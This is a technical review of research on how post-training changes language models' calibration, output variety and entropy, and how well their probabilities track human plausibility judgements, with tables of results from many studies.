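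The AUC for this model, computed over pairs of one right and one wrong answer, is 0.65. ECE doesn't measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the model gave every answer a confidence of 0.68, its ECE would fall to zero and its AUC to 0.5, so it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. For this reason, *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) adds a ranking measure, which tracks how accuracy changes as a model answers only the questions on which its confidence is highest. Other papers add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which worsens with poor calibration and with poor discrimination. ECE also depends on how researchers draw the bins, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* points out, so small differences in ECE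 between papers mean little.

### The first comparisons, in 2022 and 2023

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, mainly studied base models. Calibration improved with model size and with worked examples in the prompt. They also briefly tested a model trained from the same base models with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. Its probabilities looked very miscalibrated, but dividing its logits by 2.5 largely fixed the problem on several tasks.

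One would expect this result if RLHF had mainly changed the scale of the log-odds. In a test of gender bias, RLHF models scored much like a base model sampled at a lower temperature, which scales up the logits, so that test also pointed to a change of scale. The evidence is suggestive at best, because flattening probabilities can lower the ECE even when they are poor indicators of which answers are right. Kadavath and colleagues also warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature could not fix.

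OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) compared GPT-4 before and after RLHF and became the standard reference for the loss of calibration. Average accuracy on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams was 73.7% for the base model and 74.0% after RLHF, so a general loss of knowledge can't explain the loss of calibration. On individual exams, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 67.5% on the quantitative part of the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, but fell from 91.4% to 86.2% on SAT mathematics.

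Developers have mostly stopped publishing such comparisons. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* reviewed the public reports on nine recent models, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found no calibration results in any of them. Most current evidence comes from outside researchers studying models with public weights.

### Separating the training from the chat template

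Earlier studies usually tested chat models inside their chat template, which left open whether the training or the template caused the overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models on MMLU, a set of four-option questions from 57 subjects. They gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt, then tested the tuned model again with its template. They measured confidence as the probability of the answer letter.

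| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, plain prompt | ECE, tuned, template | Error rate, tuned, template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

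On average, tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 0.131. The template added another 1.1 points of accuracy and 0.027 of ECE, so the training caused most of the increase in ECE. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the base version of Llama 3.1 8B was well calibrated on MMLU and that several post-trained versions were significantly overconfident.

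The last column shows what the ECE would be if the model were certain of every answer. Both tuned Gemma models have ECEs at or near that value, while the Llama models' ECEs are only about half of it. (An ECE can slightly exceed this value because underconfident bins count too.) The label "instruction-tuned" is therefore a poor predictor of how overconfident a model will be, and the developer's training recipe seems to matter a lot. This interpretation assumes that the published values cover only each model's top answer. The paper describes scoring all four options, but under that method a model that was always certain and right 58% of the time would have an ECE of only about 0.21.

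Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report no AUC, and their Brier scores can't replace it. With the template, the tuned Gemma 3 4B has a Brier score of 0.416, almost exactly its error rate, which is again what constant certainty would produce. Its probabilities might still rank right answers above wrong ones through differences such as 0.999 against 0.99999, which are too small to show up in ECE or the Brier score.

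### Answers presented as the model's own

The same study found a second effect of the chat format, using a readout called P(True). The researcher shows the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is correct, and reads the probability the model gives to "true". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for each of the four options, once with the proposed answer in the user's turn and once with it in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it.

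When the answer appeared in the assistant's turn, P(True) was 0.158 higher on average and the ECE was 0.098 higher. The rise in P(True) ranged from 0.070 for Qwen3 30B to 0.312 for Gemma 3 4B. P(True) also rose when the questions had no listed options, by an average of 0.195 on school mathematics problems and 0.075 on an open-ended version of MMLU. For GPT-5.2, a closed model from OpenAI, it rose by 0.076. The confidence that the models stated in words also rose.

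Sycophancy, the tendency of chat models to agree with users, would have the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the models implicitly treat having given an answer as evidence for it. However, three of every four answers in the assistant's turn were wrong options that the experimenters had inserted. The experiment shows how an answer's position in the conversation affects P(True), and the effect may differ for answers that a model chose itself.

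The assistant's turn raised confidence unevenly. Some wrong answers with a confidence near zero in the user's turn reached as much as 60% in the assistant's turn. The plot that shows this pools six models, which may exaggerate the unevenness. An equal rise for every answer would be a threshold shift and would preserve the ranking, but an uneven rise can change it.

These P(True) results also show that a readout can have a low ECE while barely distinguishing right options from wrong ones. The base Gemma 3 4B had an ECE of 0.021, compared with 0.655 for the tuned model with its template, but the base model's Brier score was 0.188. Giving each of the four options a flat 25% would produce an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.1875, so the base model's P(True) distinguished right from wrong options barely, if at all. The base Llama 3.1 70B distinguished them much better, with an ECE of 0.027 and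 a Brier score of 0.099. Tuning alone left its Brier score at 0.103, and adding the template raised it to 0.183, so for this model and readout the template did far more harm than the tuning.

### Supervised tuning against reinforcement learning

Instruction-tuned models have usually been through several kinds of training, so comparing them with base models doesn't show which kind caused the overconfidence. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) trained the same three Qwen3 models in two ways, using 500 examples per task. The tasks were answering multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA and classifying messages as safe or unsafe. Supervised fine-tuning trained the models to output the correct decision immediately. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method used here without a KL penalty, let the models write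 out their reasoning first and rewarded a correct final decision. The paper's "base" models appear to have been instruction-tuned already, so the study measures the effect of further training.

The table gives the results on CommonsenseQA. The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is the highest average confidence the model could have had.

| Model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | Limit on average confidence |
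|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | None (start) | 67.5% | 0.299 | 97% |
| | Supervised | 68.6% | 0.074 | 76% |
| | GRPO | 73.7% | 0.244 | 98% |
| Qwen3 4B | None (start) | 77.0% | 0.210 | 98% |
| | Supervised | 79.1% | 0.088 | 88% |
| | GRPO | 81.8% | 0.170 | 99% |
| Qwen3 8B | None (start) | 80.5% | 0.168 | 97% |
| | Supervised | 81.3% | 0.060 | 87% |
| | GRPO | 83.8% | 0.148 | 99% |

GRPO lowered the ECE a little, but only because the models were right more often. Most of their answers still had a confidence close to 1. Supervised fine-tuning brought confidence down toward accuracy. It gave the lower ECE in all 12 combinations of model and dataset, including those with two datasets that the models had not trained on, while GRPO gave the higher accuracy in 11. The improvement in ECE didn't always transfer fully. On XSTest, a safety dataset outside the training data, the smallest model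 still had an ECE of 0.119 after supervised fine-tuning.

These results fit the theory, since supervised fine-tuning here applied cross-entropy directly to the token whose probability is used as the confidence. But they don't isolate the effect of the training objective, because only the GRPO models reasoned before deciding, and reasoning changes what the final token's probability measures. Yaldiz and colleagues had the starting models, before any GRPO training, write 64 reasoned answers to each question. The decision token had a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of these answers, depending on the model and task, so GRPO can't have caused those high probabilities.

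In a further experiment, Yaldiz and colleagues traced the near-certainty to the model's reasoning. They replaced it with reasoning from another question that supported a different decision, and the model switched to that decision in 92% to 100% of cases, again with a probability close to 1. Once the text has concluded that the answer is B, the letter B is almost certain to come next, whether or not B is correct. The final token's probability therefore measures how clearly the reasoning supports an answer. Any doubt about the answer would have to show up elsewhere, for example in how often repeated attempts reach different conclusions. The study reports no ranking measure, and because nearly all values are above 0.99, a ranking would depend on very small differences.

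### Calibration over meanings

Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 responses to each question and measured confidence as the share with the most common meaning. They ran more than 650 experiments on base and instruction-tuned models from four families, using two datasets of mathematics problems and two of factual questions. They asked the models for a word or phrase, a full sentence, or step-by-step reasoning.

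Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, even those with under a billion parameters. Calibration didn't improve with accuracy, whereas earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that larger models were better calibrated. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, typically because they were overconfident, so the loss of calibration after tuning isn't limited to the probability of a single answer letter.

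Nakkiran and colleagues tested Mistral 7B as a base model, after supervised fine-tuning, and after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated and the other two were better calibrated, so most of the miscalibration in these models arose during DPO. This comparison gives cleaner evidence about the effect of supervised fine-tuning than the Qwen3 results do, because all three models answered in the same style.

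Supervised fine-tuning doesn't always have this effect. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zhu and others that identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as main causes of miscalibration. Both findings can hold because cross-entropy rewards calibration only on data like the training data. Training on 500 labelled decisions teaches a model how often each decision is right in such cases. A large collection of assistant replies may contain few such cases, and its answers may sound equally sure however hard the question is.

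Step-by-step reasoning worsened calibration even in base models, making them underconfident on mathematics problems. Their most common answer was almost always right but often made up only a modest share of the samples. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on harder, competition-style problems. Comparing a base model that answers directly with a chat model that reasons first therefore mixes the effects of training and reasoning.

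Nakkiran and colleagues explain this by arguing that a base model's confidence can be calibrated only if the model can predict, before writing the first word, how its answers will be distributed. This is feasible for a question about a capital city but much harder for a problem that takes a page of working. They tested their explanation by training small add-on modules to predict the answer distributions of Qwen2.5 base models on school mathematics. Where the module predicted well, the model was also well calibrated.

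### Whether confidence still ranks errors below successes

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, directly compare ranking in a base model and a chat model. They call their measure "calibration", but it is an AUC for predicting whether an answer is right. They took 1,000 factual questions from each of two datasets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and sampled 12 answers to each question from the 7B versions of Llama 2 base and Llama 2 chat. They mapped the answers to points, with similar meanings closer together, and used the spread of the points as the model's uncertainty. They then repeated the test with the 12 samples divided among paraphrases of the question.

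| Samples | TriviaQA, base | TriviaQA, chat | Natural Questions, base | Natural Questions, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 from one wording | 0.875 | 0.792 | 0.778 | 0.681 |
| 2 from each of 6 wordings | 0.881 | 0.836 | 0.779 | 0.731 |

The chat model's uncertainty still separated right from wrong answers far better than chance, though clearly less well than the base model's. Paraphrasing the questions hardly affected the base model but improved the chat model's results enough to roughly halve the gap. Changes in wording also accounted for a larger share of the variation in the chat model's answers. The chat model's uncertainty therefore ranked answers less well partly because the model depended too much on the exact wording of the question.

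Another part may come from the sampling. Suppose post-training raises the probabilities of the top answers to two questions to 0.98 and 0.999. Twelve samples will all agree 78% of the time on the first question and 99% on the second, so the two will usually look equally certain. Their log probabilities would still rank them correctly. A drop in an AUC computed from a few samples can therefore reflect sharpening alone. Cox and colleagues sharpened the distributions further by sampling the Llama models at a temperature of 0.6.

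A 2025 paper by Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, cited by Nakkiran and colleagues, found that the probabilities chat models assign to multiple-choice answers are miscalibrated but still predict correctness. Together, the ranking results suggest that post-trained confidence can still be used to sort answers by risk of error, with some loss, even when its numerical value is badly wrong.

### The right set of answers, wrongly divided

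Some texts imply the correct probability of each option, and a model is calibrated in this sense if it assigns those probabilities. In *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024) tested this with sentences about drawing a marble from a bag with stated numbers of each colour, or picking a whole number at random from a stated range. They tested eight pairs of base and chat models from 2023 and 2024, plus four OpenAI models.

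Chat models put much more of their probability on valid next words than base models did. In the marble task, the total probability given to the two colours ranged from 0.54 to 1.00 for chat models and from 0.30 to 0.54 for base models. But the chat models divided that probability badly between the colours. With 98 blue marbles and 99 red ones, GPT-4o gave "red" a probability of 99.7%. Always giving 70% to the more numerous colour came closer to the correct probabilities than any of the chat models did.

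The number-picking task allows a fairer comparison because most base models already had a high answer mass on it. Distance in the table is the Wasserstein distance between the model's probabilities and the correct ones, where zero is a perfect match. The correct probability of the top number averages 0.23.

| Model | Answer mass, base → chat | Distance, base → chat | Probability of top number, base → chat |
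|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 → 0.78 | 0.17 → 0.43 | 0.25 → 0.60 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 0.92 → 0.95 | 0.13 → 0.22 | 0.26 → 0.33 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.16 → 0.71 | 0.32 → 0.82 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.96 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.59 | 0.29 → 0.68 |

Across the eight pairs, the average probability of the top number rose from 28% to 66%. Lovering and colleagues attribute part of the base models' better scores to low answer mass, but the answer mass they report, 0.82 to 0.96, is high enough that this can explain little of the difference. The prompts are a more serious confound because the chat models received instructions to match their probabilities to the numbers in the text, while the base models only continued the sentence.

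Sharpening explains only part of the change, because it would leave the most likely number the same, and the base and chat versions agreed on that number in only 48% of cases. In the marble task, GPT-4o-mini gave "purple" a probability of 99.8% when there were 51 purple marbles and 98 white ones, although the correct probability was 34%. When the colours were exchanged, so that purple was more common, it gave "purple" a lower probability, about 90%. No rescaling or change of threshold could make these two probabilities follow the number of purple marbles.

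## Tests of output variety, stage by stage

After post-training, models tend to spread their probability over fewer outputs than their base models did. GPT-4o-mini's near-certainty about purple marbles is an extreme example. Researchers measure the spread of a distribution q by its entropy, −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ, which is the average surprisal of tokens drawn from q. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and ln k when k tokens share it equally. Some researchers interpret low entropy as certainty, and others interpret high entropy as disagreement among people. Either interpretation can be wrong if post-training narrowed the distribution for some other reason.

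### The text-davinci-002 episode

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a forum post from the AI safety company Conjecture, was an influential early report of this narrowing. It described text-davinci-002, an instruction-following version of GPT-3 that OpenAI offered at the time. When asked "are bugs real?", the model gave nearly the same reply every time, that there is no one answer, and it assigned many of the tokens a probability above 99%. When it was asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, its probabilities strongly favored 97. The older base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly across the numbers, slightly favoring 42.

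If post-training had only sharpened the distribution, raising the sampling temperature would have reversed the effect. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference, and that at 1.9 the text became nonsense before the stock reply changed. The model's ranking of the numbers also looked unrelated to davinci's. These results suggest that the ranking itself changed, but some of the differences from davinci may predate the instruction tuning, because OpenAI built text-davinci-002 from a different base model, code-davinci-002.

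The post originally blamed RLHF, but was later corrected because OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top mark. Those outputs came from a mix of earlier models, possibly including some trained with RLHF, so text-davinci-002 could have reproduced patterns that came from RLHF. A follow-up at Conjecture tested text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, and found that it did not settle on 97. On a handful of random-number prompts, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the two tuned models.

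A few prompts aren't enough to show whether training has reduced output variety, and the entropy of a single token can miss the reduction entirely. *Mysteries of mode collapse* retells an anecdote from Paul Christiano about a model that OpenAI had trained too hard on a reward for positive sentiment. Its text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. Such a model may have many options for each next word even though its text always reaches the same ending.

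### Which stage narrows the output

In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) measured the variety of both next-token predictions and complete outputs after each step of a controlled training pipeline. Supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affected the two differently, so neither measure can replace the other.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) follows three lines of models that start from the same 7B Olmo 3 base model. The Think line learns to reason at length before answering, and its fine-tuning data came from two teacher models. The Instruct line starts from the fine-tuned Think model and continues with data from several sources. RL-Zero applies reinforcement learning directly to the base model. The researchers sampled 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks,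 converted each answer to a vector representing its meaning, and averaged the distances between pairs. The table gives the changes in percentage points, with the base model's variety as 100%.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Instruct line began with the fine-tuned Think model, so its own supervised stage raised variety from 38% to 62% of the base model's, although the same loss function had narrowed the Think model's output. This fits the theory that cross-entropy pulls the probabilities toward the frequencies in the demonstrations, since answers from two teachers probably vary less than answers from many sources. But the two datasets also differ in other ways. For instance, the Instruct data omit the reasoning and include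 examples of function calling.

DPO reduced variety by 23 points in the Instruct line but by only 4 in the Think line, where little variety remained after supervised fine-tuning. The loss at one stage depends on the stages before it, which may explain why earlier studies attributed the loss to different stages.

RL-Zero training barely changed the models' variety, although reinforcement learning without a KL penalty is predicted to narrow the output. This is unsurprising because the training also barely changed their accuracy on GSM8K. The RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think. In the Instruct line, where the same kind of training followed the other stages, it removed 37 points of variety on GSM8K alone.

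Karouzos and colleagues also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell and variety did not recover, which suggests that the narrowing comes from the models' weights rather than the reasoning format.

Their study compares sampled texts and does not examine token probabilities. This matters because variety in wording and in meaning can move in opposite directions. On a story-writing task, a score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise may be due only to the base model repeating itself more. Distances in meaning can also miss some narrowing. According to *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse*, stories converge on the same emotional arcs and types of opening even after training with methods designed to preserve diversity.

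### Fewer wrong answers, or more similar right ones

A model that stops making mistakes also loses variety, because wrong answers differ from right ones and from each other. For tasks with checkable answers, Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured variety twice, once across all 16 answers and once across only the correct ones. The table shows how much of the total loss remained among correct answers.

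| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three datasets) | 57–64% |
| Programming (MBPP) | 38% |
| Programming (HumanEval) | under 10% |

Nearly all the loss of variety on HumanEval came from fewer wrong programs, while most of the loss on IFEval came from correct answers becoming more alike. A fall in entropy can therefore reflect better knowledge on one task and only more uniform answers on another, even in the same model.

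On GSM8K, about 8.5 of the base model's 16 answers were right, and those contained the equivalent of 1.7 distinct solutions. The Think and Instruct models each got about 15 right, with the equivalent of 1.3 to 1.6 distinct solutions. The real gap is probably larger, because the number of distinct solutions tends to grow with the number of correct answers, and the base model had fewer.

This uniformity weakens one of the measures of confidence, the share of samples that agree on an answer. Taking the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4. When the samples nearly always agree, their agreement can't show which questions the model still gets wrong. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, taking the most common answer lowered every model's accuracy because the samples tended to agree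 on the misconception.

*Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) reports that supervised fine-tuning on reasoning tasks raised Pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, but quickly lowered Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Reinforcement learning didn't restore Pass@k. So, as far as k samples could show, the fine-tuned models had lost some rare but correct solutions. The log probabilities they assign to those solutions might still be informative.

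### First-token entropy during reinforcement learning

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on instructions and then trained it with GRPO on scores from a reward model. The entropy of the reply's first token, which depends only on the prompt and not on text the model has already sampled, fell steadily from epoch to epoch.

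Tomihari traces part of the fall in output variety to the geometry of the network. A token's logit is the inner product of that token's row in the final matrix with the last layer's state. In Pythia 2.8B, the states for different inputs point in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.61, where 1 means the same direction. When training rewards a token in one context, it adds a multiple of that context's state to the token's row, which also raises the token's logit in every context with a similar state. Since the model mostly samples tokens that already have high probability, rewarding its samples tends to raise those probabilities further. The proof covers only the update to the final matrix, and changes in the rest of the network may counteract the effect. If the effect is large in practice, variety could also fall on text unlike the training prompts, including the test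 sentences that linguists use.

To see which data caused the fall in entropy, Tomihari divided the training data by reward and trained for one epoch. First-token entropy was 1.52 for the high-reward group and 2.44 for the low-reward group. In nats, these values correspond to about 5 and 11 equally likely tokens. He concludes that most of the narrowing comes from high-reward responses. However, the prompts in that group may already have allowed fewer ways to begin a response.

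*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against treating entropy as a measure of knowledge. The researchers gave models random rewards, which carry no information about which answers are right, and varied the prompts.

| Starting model | Training prompts | Entropy | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3, fine-tuned | 100 in mathematics | Fell slightly | GSM8K: 86% to about 32% |
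| Olmo 3, fine-tuned | 10,000 mixed | Rose sharply | Collapsed on all three benchmarks |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 100 in mathematics | Stayed low | Rose |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 10,000 from chats | Jumped and stayed high | Little gain on one benchmark, a loss on another |

In the first row, the model became slightly more certain while losing most of its ability to solve the problems. Its scores on general knowledge and following instructions fell by only about two or three points. Clay and colleagues explain that random rewards on a few repeated prompts reinforce whatever the model already tends to produce. This helps a model whose most likely answers are right, as with Qwen, and may entrench errors in others. The narrow and broad sets also differ in how often each prompt recurs, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of topic breadth, but it does show that low entropy can accompany either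 a gain or a large loss of accuracy.

### What perplexity and entropy measure afterwards

Perplexity is e raised to the average surprisal per token of a text. Researchers use it to measure how well a model predicts the text, or how typical the text is of what the model has learned. Entropy and perplexity are closely related in a base model, because if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in human text, its entropy equals its expected average surprisal on that text. This no longer holds after sharpening. The table extends the earlier example, in which one word follows a context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time.

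| | Base model (0.70 on the first word) | Sharpened model (0.99) |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Average surprisal of human text | 0.61 | 1.39 |
| Perplexity of human text | 1.84 | 4.01 |
| Perplexity of its own samples | 1.84 | 1.06 |

The sharpened model predicts its own text almost perfectly but predicts human text much worse than before. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, which had higher perplexity than their base models on nine collections of text, including chat data like that used to train assistants. The RLHF models remained worse even after both they and the base models were trained further on each collection, so a short round of ordinary language modelling does not easily restore the lost predictive accuracy.

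On their own text, the RLHF models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base models. But on human text, they gave a non-negligible probability (above 10⁻⁸) to slightly more tokens than the base models did. This result doesn't fit uniform sharpening, and it counts against the worry that narrowing spreads to all text. An entropy figure for a chat model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who wrote the preceding text.

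The probabilities that RLHF models assign to their own text are also uneven. Li, Shi and colleagues sampled 100 replies to each of 80 prompts and found that the most common sequence of ten tokens appeared, on average, in 60% of an RLHF model's replies. They call such recurring passages "anchor spans". The spans appear in much the same order from reply to reply, while the text between them varies. The base models showed no such structure, even when the sampling settings gave both kinds of model about the same variety of short word sequences. An average entropy over a whole reply mixes the nearly fixed spans with the freer text between them, and low surprisal inside a span mainly indicates that the model is producing a stock passage.

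Rescaling the probabilities could raise perplexity without changing the order of the tokens. To test this, Li, Shi and colleagues had Llama 2 models predict the last word of passages from LAMBADA, a collection of narratives, and counted how many wrong tokens ranked above the right one. This count depends only on the order of the tokens, not on the size of their probabilities.

| Llama 2 | Right token ranked first, base → RLHF | Wrong tokens ranked higher, base → RLHF |
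|---|---|---|
| 7B | 68.4% → 56.7% | 7.6 → 10.0 |
| 70B | 67.6% → 66.5% | 6.2 → 8.6 |

The ranking of tokens got worse at both sizes, so adjusting the temperature cannot restore the base model's predictions. In the 70B model, the right token came first almost as often as before, and most of the damage was among lower-ranked tokens. Readouts that use only the top choice may therefore remain reliable in larger models even where surprisal, which depends on the whole distribution, does not.

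### Spread as a measure of human disagreement

Some researchers, including Santurkar and colleagues (2023), simulate surveys by reading the first-token probabilities of the answer letters (*Survey Response Generation*, 2025). A newer method asks the model to write a percentage for each option. *QSTN* (2025), a software framework for giving questionnaires to models, credits this method to Meister and colleagues (2025). The written percentages can differ from the token probabilities. For example, a model could write that 60% of people would choose A while putting 99% of its own probability on the letter A.

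In *SimBench*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared 45 models' predictions with human answers from 20 datasets, including opinion surveys, moral dilemmas and economic choices. They scored each prediction by its total variation distance from the human answers, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability across the answer options. A perfect match scores 100, and a model that always divides its probability evenly among the options scores 0 on average.

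Suppose a dataset has two questions, each with two options. People answer the first 90 to 10 and the second 60 to 40. An even split has distances of 0.4 and 0.1 from these answers, which average 0.25. A model that predicts 99 to 1 on both questions has distances of 0.09 and 0.39, so it scores 100 × (1 − 0.09/0.25) = 64 on the first and −56 on the second. Overconfidence lowers the score much more on questions where people disagree.

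In *SimBench*, instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agree and worsened them on questions that divide people. According to the paper, tuning helps because models follow instructions better and hurts because it lowers their entropy. The net effect was positive in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B scored 13.3 as a base model and 27.6 after instruction tuning, and the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8. Several small tuned models did worse than predicting an even split among the answers.

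These scores do not show that post-training improved token probabilities as a measure of opinion. *SimBench* used first-token probabilities for base models but written percentages for tuned ones, so the comparison combines the effects of training and of changing the readout. It made the switch because written percentages consistently did much better than token probabilities in a separate test of tuned models. A post-trained model may therefore be able to estimate roughly how opinions divide, even though its own answers no longer reflect that division.

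*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran, 2025) gives a non-survey example in which models write only positive reviews of books that received mixed reviews from people.

Post-trained models can be either less or more varied than people. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measured the probability that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divided it by the same probability for people. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers and the model splits 90 to 10, the ratio is 0.82/0.52, or about 1.6. Three of four instruction-tuned models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 on three large opinion surveys. On programming problems, where the researchers used similarity between programs instead of exact matches, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied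 than the human programmers. Fine-tuning on enough human answers brought both high and low ratios closer to 1.

A ratio of 1 shows only that the amount of variety is right. A model that splits 40 to 60 where people split 60 to 40 also has a ratio of 1, even though it favors the answer that fewer people chose. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the two coincidence probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence from the human distribution to the model's. A model that predicts human answers well must therefore have about the right amount of variety, but the converse does not hold.

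### Certainty, style and habit

Low entropy can come from certainty about the answer or from a fixed way of wording it. When each possible first token belongs to one answer, the entropy splits exactly into these two parts:

H(token) = H(answer) + Σ P(answer) · H(wording | answer)

In the earlier example of a demonstrator's habits, "Yes" had a probability of 0.63 and "Correct" had 0.07. If "No" has the remaining 0.30, the entropy is 0.84 nats, of which 0.61 comes from uncertainty about the answer and 0.23 from the choice between "Yes" and "Correct". A model that learned to always write "Yes" for an affirmative answer would have the same confidence in the answer, but its entropy would be 0.61 nats, more than a quarter lower.

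Style probably explains much of the fall that Tomihari measured, since the first token of a reply to an open-ended request mostly determines how the reply begins. Researchers can remove the effect of style by adding up the probabilities of equivalent wordings or by grouping sampled answers by meaning.

If the entropy over answers is also low, the cause may still be a learned habit rather than certainty. Certainty should be lower on questions the model tends to get wrong, and it should shift when the facts in the prompt change. Llama 2 chat partly passed this test, because its uncertainty still separated right answers from wrong ones. A habit persists even when the evidence gives no reason for it. For example, text-davinci-002's most probable number usually stayed the same after small changes to the prompt, and when a prompt described the roll of a fair die, the model gave the highest number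 the most probability.

Dice and marbles are useful for testing output variety because the correct probabilities are known, so any strong preference that departs from them is an error. Opinion questions have no correct answer, so the same test requires survey data. If a model puts 99% on one option, that may be a fair estimate when nearly all respondents chose it, but when respondents split evenly, it reflects a bias in the model.

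## Comparisons with human judgements and reading times

Human plausibility ratings, grammaticality judgements and word-by-word reading times provide independent measures of plausibility, grammar and reading difficulty. Several studies have run the same test on base models and on the chat models made from them, which shows whether a readout still tracks its target. Whether it does depends on what the readout compares and, to a surprising extent, on the model family.

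### Plausible and implausible events

Kauf and colleagues tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, all with 7 billion parameters. They used minimal pairs of sentences, in which one sentence describes a plausible event and the other a less plausible one. People had rated every sentence from 1 to 7 for how plausible or typical its event was. A model gets a pair right if it gives the plausible sentence the higher log probability, so guessing scores 0.50. Each table cell gives the base model's accuracy and then the tuned model's.

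| Implausible sentence (example) | Mistral | Falcon | MPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible: "The laptop bought the teacher" | 0.95 → 0.93 | 0.97 → 0.94 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Atypical: "The actor won the battle" | 0.91 → 0.93 | 0.92 → 0.91 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Unlikely roles: "The boy tutored the nanny" | 0.82 → 0.73 | 0.79 → 0.74 | 0.71 → 0.71 | 0.95 |

Scores on the first two sets barely changed. On the hardest set, Mistral's score fell by nine points, Falcon's by five (not a significant change) and MPT's not at all. Even the base models scored far below people on that set.

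The hardest set also contains each event in the passive voice, as in "The boy was tutored by the nanny". Much of the base models' advantage over tuned models came from active sentences, and in a statistical model of the results it nearly vanished in the passive. Tuning probably changed the probabilities that the models assign to particular wordings. If it had removed the knowledge that nannies tutor boys, the tuned models should have done worse in both voices.

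A second experiment, with 100 items from a study of human comprehension, tested plausibility in context. "The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but makes sense after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween". A model passes if it gives "beak" a higher probability when the canary sentence comes first than when "Anna was definitely a very cute child" comes first. The base models passed on 97% to 99% of items and the tuned models on 90% to 96%.

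The choice of what to score affected the results more than tuning did. When Kauf and colleagues scored the probability of the whole target sentence instead of a single word such as "beak", the base models passed only 76% to 79% of items and the tuned models 77% to 84%. The researchers explain that the models adjust quickly after an unexpected word. The words after "beak" sometimes get even higher probabilities in the unhelpful context, which offsets the low probability of "beak".

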